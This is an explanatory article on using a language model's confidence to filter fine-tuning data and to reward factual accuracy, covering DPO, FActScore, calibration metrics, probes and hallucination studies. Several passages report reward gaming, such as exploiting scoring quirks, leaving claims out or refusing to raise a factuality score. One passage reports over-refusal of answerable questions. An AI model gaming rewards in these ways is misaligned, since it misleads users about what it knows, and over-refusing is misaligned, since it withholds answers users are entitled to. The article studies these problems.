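# Using a language model's confidence to filter its fine-tuning data and to reward it for factual accuracy

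## Factual errors, fine-tuning and the case for using confidence

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word using the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Much of what these models write about the world is true, but they also present false statements as fact, and these read just like the true ones. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. Since 2023, several groups have tried to reduce hallucinations using the model's own confidence, an estimate of the probability the model assigns to an answer or claim being correct. Some filter the texts that the model imitates during fine-tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), removing facts in which the model has low confidence. Others score the model's own answers by confidence and train it to favor higher-scoring answers.

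Larger and better models still make factual errors. In November 2026 the best score on an index of factual recall and hallucination that runs from −100 to +100 was 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were usually right, but they gave wrong and outdated answers in the same confident tone, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

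### How a model learns to answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The loss is high wherever the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Models learn most of their factual knowledge during pretraining, but they do not yet reliably answer questions. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a pretrained model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in ordinary text.

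The loss formula does not measure whether an answer is true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replied "idk, probably Paris?" would be right nearly every time but would still have a very high loss, because the training text words the answer differently. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, would have a lower loss.

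Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss and changes the text. People, or a stronger model, write a good answer $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the pretrained model learns to imitate it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and a reward $r(x,y)$ scores each one. Training for reward alone tends to produce answers that exploit quirks of the scoring, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

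$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the answers that the model now writes. It grows, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, when the trained model puts probability where the reference model would not. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

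$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is therefore the old model with its answers reweighted by reward. An answer to which the old model gave no probability stays at zero, however high its reward. Goldberg raises the practical version of this: a model that never produces "I don't know" gives the reward nothing to encourage, so some supervised examples of it have to come first.

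Scores are often harder to get than comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. The standard Bradley–Terry model takes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for $\pi^*$ for the reward and put the result into this model. The awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, because only the difference between two rewards matters, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

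$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$ above its value under the reference model, and it serves as the reward.

Each update of direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, with the largest changes when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The loss does not depend on where the ranking came from, so either human judges or a measure of confidence can supply it.

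### Counting true claims

To say whether any of this makes a model more factual, one needs a measure for answers that are partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported information, so even the sentence is too large a unit. They split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked every claim against a knowledge source $C$, in their case Wikipedia. For an answer $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$, factual precision is the share that the source supports:

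$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over its answers. On short biographies, human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3% and the older InstructGPT 42.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure.

Precision doesn't measure coverage, which is the amount of correct information a model gives, counted in supported claims or correctly answered questions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate but which never explains how she returned to the line of succession. In their tests, the seven-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of around 40%, but Vicuna made about 46 claims per biography and Alpaca made 17.

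Refusals, answers that decline to give the information, make the gap much wider. The original FActScore leaves them out of the average, which already helps a model that refuses to answer about the obscure people on whom it would have done worst. Some later work counts a refusal as a fully supported answer. Under that rule ChatGPT, which declined 14.2% of the requests, would move from 58.3 to about 64 with no change in its claims.

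Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, use this more generous rule and also report enough other results to show its effect. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on ordinary answers, and then on answers from which they had removed the claims the model could not consistently recall. They call the second method Recall Rewrite. When too little of an answer was left, they replaced it with a refusal, which happened in 302 cases. In another run, they used the same filter but kept only 100 of the refusals. The table gives the results on 500 biographies; the last column is calculated from the others.

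| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore, refusals counted as 100% | Average over answered biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | about 34 |
| Recall Rewrite, 302 refusals | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | about 52 |
| Recall Rewrite, 100 refusals | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% | 49.7 | about 42 |

The headline gain of 42 points falls to about 19 when only the biographies the models wrote are counted. Part of that smaller gain comes from selection, because Becker and colleagues found that the refusals were almost all for people about whom the ordinary model makes things up. Refusing those requests is reasonable, but the filtered model also gave half as many supported claims, and a model that refused all 500 requests would have scored a perfect 100. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative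 policy, not to better writing at equal coverage. Min and colleagues had already recommended reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims with every FActScore. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether a model makes fewer errors because it is more accurate or because it makes fewer claims.

### One biography, two uses of confidence

Suppose a human writer correctly states in a training answer that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, plays the cello and has a 1733 cello nicknamed Petunia. Suppose also that a small model, when asked, reliably produces the birthplace and the instrument but not the nickname. A fact's familiarity is the degree to which a model already holds it before fine-tuning. One rough way to estimate familiarity is to ask the model the question behind each claim twenty times and count the answers that agree with the claim. Say that 19 answers give Paris, all 20 give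 the cello and one gives Petunia.

A filter with a threshold of one half deletes the nickname, and the model learns to imitate a biography with the two remaining facts. The deleted sentence was true, and the filter removed it only because this model had not learned that fact. A filter using a larger model's confidence might well have kept it. A cruder filter would discard the whole biography, including the two familiar facts.

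Using confidence as a reward doesn't require the human-written biography, because the model writes several of its own. One gives Paris, the cello and an invented nickname, Clementine, which appears in only two of twenty repeated answers. Its average confidence is (0.95 + 1.00 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.68. A second biography stops after the cello and averages 0.975. The shorter biography is therefore preferred, and the two form a preference pair for DPO. If the same averages are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the exact solution above multiplies the odds of the shorter biography against the longer one by about 18 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by only 1.3 when $\beta = 1$.

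So the filter changes what the model imitates, while the reward acts on the sentences the model writes itself, including made-up claims that weren't in any training text. Both make the made-up nickname less likely. But a third biography that said only that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello would average 1.00 and score higher than the other two. Averaging over claims rewards leaving things out, and anyone who uses the average as a reward has to correct for that.

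### Where the idea came from

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own accuracy. They had a model answer a question and then asked the same model how probable it was that the answer was true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. For example, about 80% of the answers to which they gave a probability of 80% were correct. Their judgements of their own free-form answers were also useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained predictions carried over only partly from trivia to mathematics and code, where they were poorly calibrated.

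The argument about fine-tuning came to wide notice on April 19, 2023, when John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, gave a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley (Berkeley News' *chatgpt developer john schulman on making ai more truthful* has the recording). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a small function that reads answers off it. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output the fact it has. If another asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph has no entry for *Solo*, the model learns to produce a plausible answer without the knowledge to support it. This happens even though the training text is correct, and the people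 who write the answers cannot tell when it happens because they do not know what is in the graph.

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* had made the point more generally. When a demonstrator has information that the learner lacks, the learner can match the demonstrator only by guessing that information and acting as if it had observed it. Conversely, a learner that imitates a less informed demonstrator will withhold some of its own information.

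Goldberg's restatement ends with a stronger conclusion, that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, because nobody knows which training facts are unfamiliar to the model. But if the model's confidence indicates familiarity even roughly, trainers can filter out the *Solo* examples and continue with supervised training. For reinforcement learning, Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for an error, but warned that the model might then say "I don't know" too often, even to questions it could have answered correctly (over-refusal). This scheme still requires a way to check whether answers are correct. Tian and colleagues used the model's confidence in place of that check.

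Readers immediately objected to Goldberg's post. One pointed to OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, in which the supervised models hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and those trained further with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only at the largest size. There was also an objection that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it might simply add *Solo* to the graph. Both objections were fair, since Schulman had offered no experiment to support his argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the argument in a controlled experiment, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) continues the work on the mechanism.

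Even if Schulman was right, unfamiliar facts in the training data are not the only source of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala presents a proof that pretraining by itself encourages false statements, and adds that later training commonly penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. Filtering the fine-tuning data, even perfectly, would not fix either problem.

### Four premises

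The case for using confidence comes down to four claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Confidence tracks truth. Both uses depend on this. A model that is sure Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute would lead a filter to delete the cello and a reward to favour the flute.

2. Unfamiliar facts in the training answers cause false answers elsewhere. Only the filter needs this one. If learning about Petunia did not make the model invent nicknames for other musicians' instruments, there would be little reason to delete a true sentence.

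3. Removing such facts lowers the number of errors at an acceptable cost. The cost is coverage: true details that the model no longer gives, and questions that it declines although it could have answered them.

4. Rewarding confidence makes answers truer and not only surer. The model in the example can raise its score by dropping Clementine. It can also raise it by giving Clementine twenty times out of twenty.

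## How a model's confidence is measured and how well it tracks truth

Filters and rewards rely on a measure of the model's confidence. This measure can come from the probabilities of the words in an answer, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's reply to a question about its answer, or its internal activations. These methods often disagree about the same claim, so each needs its own test of whether confidence tracks truth.

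### Word probabilities

The simplest measure is the probability that the model gives to the answer itself. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the token probability is

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another factor below one, so longer answers score lower. Taking the $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens, corrects for this. Some researchers use only the probability of the answer's first token, or the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens.

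Token probability also falls for reasons unrelated to truth. A model may waver between "cellist" and "cello player", or between giving Yo-Yo Ma's instrument first and giving his birthplace first, with no doubt about either fact. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) introduced claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to leave out both kinds of wavering. For each word $x_j$ of a claim $C$, the method takes the model's most probable alternatives at that position, usually ten, and puts each in the word's place. A second model then compares each altered text with the original. Some alternatives entail the original, so they keep its meaning. Others contradict it, so they make a rival claim of the same type. The rest are neutral, and CCP ignores them:

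$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})},\qquad U(C)=1-\prod_{j\in C}\mathrm{CCP}(x_j)$$

Here $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th alternative for the word, and $U(C)$ is the uncertainty of the whole claim. Suppose that alternatives that keep the meaning have 0.6 of the probability, contradicting ones have 0.2 and neutral ones have 0.2. The word then scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Function words such as "the" always score 1, so if the claim has one other content word, which scores 0.9, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325. Long claims still tend to get higher uncertainty because the scores are multiplied. For example, ten words that each score 0.95 give an uncertainty of 0.40.

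### Repeated answers and self-assessment

Sampling agreement needs only the model's answers. Tian and colleagues turn each claim into a question, have a model answer it twenty times and group the answers by meaning. The share in the largest group is the confidence. Semantic entropy uses the other groups as well. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, compute it from the probabilities $p(c_i \mid x)$ of the $C$ groups of answers to a prompt $x$:

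$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p(c_i \mid x)$$

Agreement is 0.5 if ten of twenty answers name the cello and ten name the viola, and also if ten name the cello and the other ten each name a different instrument. Semantic entropy is higher in the second case.

One can also ask the model to judge an answer. P(True) is the probability it gives to the word "True" when a prompt shows a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), found that the judgements improved when the prompt first showed the model several of its own answers to the question. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how confident it is in an answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) asks for a number between 0 ("completely unsure") and 100 ("absolutely certain") and divides it by 100. Stated confidence can be measured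 even in commercial chatbots that don't provide token probabilities.

### Probes and recall tests

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Given the activation vector $h$ that the model produces when it processes a claim, the probe estimates the probability that the claim is true as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. It learns $w$ and $b$ from claims already labeled true or false, so unlike the other measures, it needs labels from an outside source. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the probe uses activations from a middle layer at the last token of the claim. Its training labels come from an automatic check against reference documents about people and subjects that appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the test.

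Asking a model the same recall question repeatedly resembles measuring sampling agreement, except that the answers are compared with a reference answer instead of with each other. Simhi and colleagues collect six answers per question, one by always taking the most probable token and five by random sampling. They count the fact as known if all six answers match the reference and as unknown if none do. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters answered about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, correctly all six times and about 30% incorrectly all six times. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* uses a similar test to sort facts into its four SliCK categories.

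### Confidence in an answer is not familiarity with a fact

Suppose a model answers "flute" all twenty times when asked what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. Its confidence in its own answer, measured by agreement, is 20/20, while its familiarity with the training answer, "cello", is 0/20. A reward uses agreement, but a filter for human-written answers should use familiarity. If the filter used agreement, it would keep the "cello" example even though the model never gave that answer.

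In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The correct answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability of about zero and never appeared in 1,000 samples.

A reward can confuse the model's confidence in its most common answer with its confidence in the claim being scored. Tian and colleagues' score is the share of sampled answers in the largest group, whether or not the claim belongs to that group. If a generated biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist and the model answers "cello" all twenty times it is asked what he plays, the flute claim scores 1. Counting only the answers that match the claim would give it 0.

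CCP, token probability, P(True) and probes can score text from any writer, and Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) used CCP this way in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* to estimate a model's familiarity with human-written answers. But a score does not mean the same thing for human-written text as for the model's own. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had each model answer the same questions under two prompts and compared the token probabilities of the two answers. When both answers were scored under one of the prompts, the answer written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average. When they were scored after only the bare question, the difference was 0.008. A threshold chosen on a model's own answers would therefore delete too much human-written text. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their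 cut-off on the human-written claims, marking the most uncertain quarter of them.

### Ordering claims and stating probabilities

Three measures show how well confidence matches the truth. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

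where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $s_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better for both, and the Brier score can also serve as a training reward. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random and 1 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

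If a model gives a confidence of 0.6 to each of ten claims, six of them true, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and a filter can't use the scores to tell true claims from false ones. If another model gives 0.2 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one, its calibration error is 0.52 and its Brier score is worse (0.39 against 0.24), but a threshold between the two values separates the claims perfectly. A filter needs this kind of ordering. A user who reads "I am 60% sure" also needs calibration, because the user treats the number as the probability that the claim is true.

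Filters also depend somewhat on the scale of the scores. In the Volvo example, a probe gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", 0.465 and every wrong answer less than 0.07. The probe ranked the correct answer first, but a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would delete it. Rewards that average over claims have a similar problem. A biography with claims scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a higher average than one with two claims scored 0.5, but taking the square root of every score gives the second biography the higher average, even though the order of the claims is unchanged.

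The Brier score also depends on what the confidence refers to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in a single answer from confidence that the model can answer the question. If 70% of a model's answers to a question are correct, the ideal confidence that it can answer the question is 0.7, while the ideal confidence in any one answer is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A confidence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 when measured against single answers, entirely because the answers vary randomly, but a perfect score of 0 when measured against the 70% success rate.

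### How well the measures work

Much of the work on filters and rewards uses biographies, on which the measures beat chance by modest margins. The paper that introduced CCP tested it on English biographies of 100 famous people written by four models, using FActScore's automatic checks as the truth. AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 for CCP, from 0.54 to 0.64 for plain token probability, and from 0.53 to 0.61 for P(True). CCP scored 0.66 on two of the models, which means that it gave the false claim higher confidence in about one in three pairs of a true and a false claim. Errors in the labels probably account for some of these mistakes, since FActScore agreed with human checkers on only 77.2% of a small sample of claims.

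Newer models do better on some tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares four on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, and BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

| Model | SuperGPQA: stated confidence, AUROC | SuperGPQA: stated confidence, ECE | SuperGPQA: P(True), AUROC | BBEH: stated confidence, AUROC | BBEH: stated confidence, ECE | BBEH: P(True), AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
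| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.697 | 0.639 | 0.314 | 0.552 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.076 | – | 0.659 | 0.222 | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.087 | 0.705 | 0.666 | 0.256 | 0.593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.025 | – | 0.696 | 0.059 | – |

Stated confidence ranked the answers better than P(True) did wherever both were available. But on the reasoning problems, every model's AUROC stayed below 0.7, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained close to calibrated. Neither benchmark tests obscure biographical details, which are what models make up most, so the high figures for exam questions may not apply to such details.

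Other recent comparisons give mixed results. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) was close to chance in three models on questions about tables, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, while a Gemini model's stated confidence reached 0.81. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. Sampling agreement had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, but it was only 0.31, and the sample was too small to show which measure was best. The same model solved few of 50 competition mathematics problems and stated a usable confidence on only three, averaging 0.92. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across three fact-checking datasets and four confidence measures.

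In Yang and colleagues' tests of confidence in the question, probes had low Brier scores on TriviaQA, between 0.10 and 0.12 for three open models, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for stated confidence, 0.17 to 0.33 for P(True) and about 0.27 for random numbers. Running a probe also takes less compute than generating a single token, while sampling agreement requires generating several full answers. On the harder SimpleQA Verified, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.47, worse than random numbers at 0.31. Fitting its scores to labelled examples, with a rule that never reverses their order, cut this to 0.03. But a small model gets few of these questions right, so any rule that moves nearly every score close to zero would also do well.

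Small changes in wording can alter such rankings. Kim and Kang kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Token probability's average AUROC over five open models and four datasets rose from 0.57 after a bare question to 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average token probability itself rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Stated confidence scored an AUROC of 0.70, so it did better than token probability in the first setting and worse in the second. A paper that reports which measure did better without giving the exact prompt therefore omits much of what determined the result.

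### Misconceptions, ambiguous questions and long answers

If most of the pretraining text on a subject repeats a misconception, a model can give the misconception a high token probability, repeat it in every sampled answer and rate it as true when asked. Drawing more samples does not help, because they all reflect the same learned error. A probe trained on labels from outside the model can in principle correct for this, but only if the model's activations distinguish the misconception from true beliefs.

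Kim and Kang's datasets include TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often answer with a common falsehood, but their main results average it with three ordinary datasets. In another experiment, which bears more directly on false statements that sound right, they gave models either the reference answer to a question or a wrong answer from another model, and asked for a probability. The right answers received only 0.056 more on average. In 22% of pairs the wrong answer received the higher number, and in 46% the two were equal. The form of the answer made a larger difference, with the standard form of a correct answer receiving 0.114 more than an equally correct alternative. This is a problem for filtering human-written text by stated confidence, because such text often words a fact differently from the way the model would.

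Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error, a low confidence score for a fact the model has learned. Tian and colleagues give the example "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?". A model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which gives an agreement of 0.5 even if it would always answer "cello" when asked about his instrument. They therefore have GPT-3.5 write narrower questions, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". The quality of the confidence score then depends on how well GPT-3.5 writes the questions.

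In long answers, the measures get worse as the text goes on. In the 2024 tests of CCP, every measure's AUROC was highest for the first two sentences of a biography and fell as more sentences were included. One likely reason is that models begin with well-known facts and reach the doubtful ones later. Another is that CCP takes the preceding text as given. Wu and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which $a = 2 + 2$ and $b = a + 1$. A model that wrongly writes $a = 3$ can then write $b = 4$ with little uncertainty. Similarly, once a biography has wrongly called Yo-Yo Ma a flutist, the model may show little uncertainty in a sentence about his flute teacher. Asking a separate question about each claim removes this dependence but requires many more answers.

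### Facts that a model holds but does not recall

A model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it, and most measures of familiarity cannot distinguish this from a lack of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested for it with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with wrong ones and counted how often each measure scored the correct answer higher. In the Volvo example, token probability ordered three of eight pairs correctly, P(True) five and a probe all eight. Across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the probe's score averaged 40% higher than that of the best measure based on output probabilities, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

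In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the correct answer had not appeared in any of the 1,000 samples. These facts would have a familiarity of zero if it were measured with recall questions. P(True) did better than token probability in every test, so models can recognize some answers that they rarely produce. P(True) did poorly on biographies and tables, but those studies tested a different task. They used AUROC to compare answers to different questions, some easy and some hard, while Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question. A filter with one threshold for a whole dataset also has to compare answers across questions.

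Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in much larger models, without access to their activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without first writing out reasoning. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11–12%.

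The definitions make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of the two tasks with the passage, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly more than half the time. A model that can name the club where Oasis first played, but not the band that first played at that club, therefore fails the recall test. Still, Gemini 3 Pro failed more often on rare facts. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, against 84.6% of the stored popular ones. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognize answers they had failed to produce.

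Small models fail mainly because they have not stored the facts. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters lacked 85% of the facts, and even the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%. For the smallest model, a filter that uses recall questions will mostly delete facts the model lacks. For a frontier model, many of the deleted facts will be ones the model has stored but has difficulty recalling, at least among facts from Wikipedia.

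### Certain and wrong

A confidence threshold misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. Simhi and colleagues set out to count such errors. To exclude cases of plain ignorance, they used only questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different but harmless instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". Depending on the model, dataset and instructions, the models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong in this way.

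Between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. An error counted as confident if the model's confidence was above the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors in equal-sized samples, rather than above a fixed probability such as 90%. For Mistral 7B, the figures imply that very roughly one to four in every hundred known questions led to a confident error.

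These errors recurred more often than random noise around the cut-off would explain. Simhi and colleagues changed the instructions and found that, of all the confident errors Mistral made on one dataset under either version, 41% appeared under both. The overlap was 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that withhold an answer when confidence is low worked well on errors in general but poorly on the confident ones. Probes did better, especially when confident errors made up 65% of their training examples. A confidence reward is not trained on such examples. It gives confident errors a high score, which trains the model to repeat them.

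### What preference training does to calibration

Further training also changes a model's confidence. Simhi and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the pretrained Mistral, about 20% of the errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues cite a similar loss of calibration in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Instruction tuning usually combines imitation with other training, so the comparison does not show how much of the change comes from preference training.

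The formula for the best policy under a reward shows how preference training could make a model overconfident. Suppose that on some set of questions, a well-calibrated pretrained model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and one alternative 0.4, and the top answer is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that raters slightly prefer the top answer whether or not it is true, with a reward difference of 0.2, and that $\beta = 0.1$. Training multiplies the odds of 1.5 by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises the top answer's probability to 0.92, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time. If the reward difference were the same for every question, training would preserve the ranking of answers by confidence, and therefore the AUROC. Real preferences vary from question to question, so training can change the ranking too.

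This argument concerns token probabilities and sampling agreement. Stated confidence can behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.025 on exam questions, which shows that a fully trained assistant can state well-calibrated numbers. For measures that rely on the model's probabilities, the model from before preference training is a safer choice. Tian and colleagues take all their confidence samples from the pretrained Llama 1 7B, even when they train Llama 2.

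## Why training on unfamiliar facts leads to false answers

Schulman argued that training a model on true but unfamiliar facts causes it to give false answers elsewhere. Filtering out those facts makes sense only if this is true. Several groups have since tested the claim by controlling which facts a model already holds and how many new ones it has to learn. They find that learning new facts does lead to more false answers and that stopping training early avoids much of the problem, but they disagree about the cause.

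### Sorting facts by familiarity

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* tested the claim on EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". The model was PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned.

The researchers first had to find out which answers the model already knew. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts each question to the model after ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all, and compared them with the reference answer. This gave four categories:

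- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer is correct under all ten prompts, as with "Who founded Science of Mind?" (Ernest Holmes).
- MaybeKnown: the most probable answer is correct under some prompts. For the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan.
- WeaklyKnown: the most probable answer is never correct, but at least one random sample is. The model's first choices for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director and actor, and "journalist" turned up only among the samples.
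- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct. Asked where Benedict is (Hubbard County), the model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

About a third of the questions were Unknown. The label seems accurate, because the model later answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whichever facts it had trained on. When the researchers instead picked the same number of questions by low P(True) score, the model could answer many more of them.

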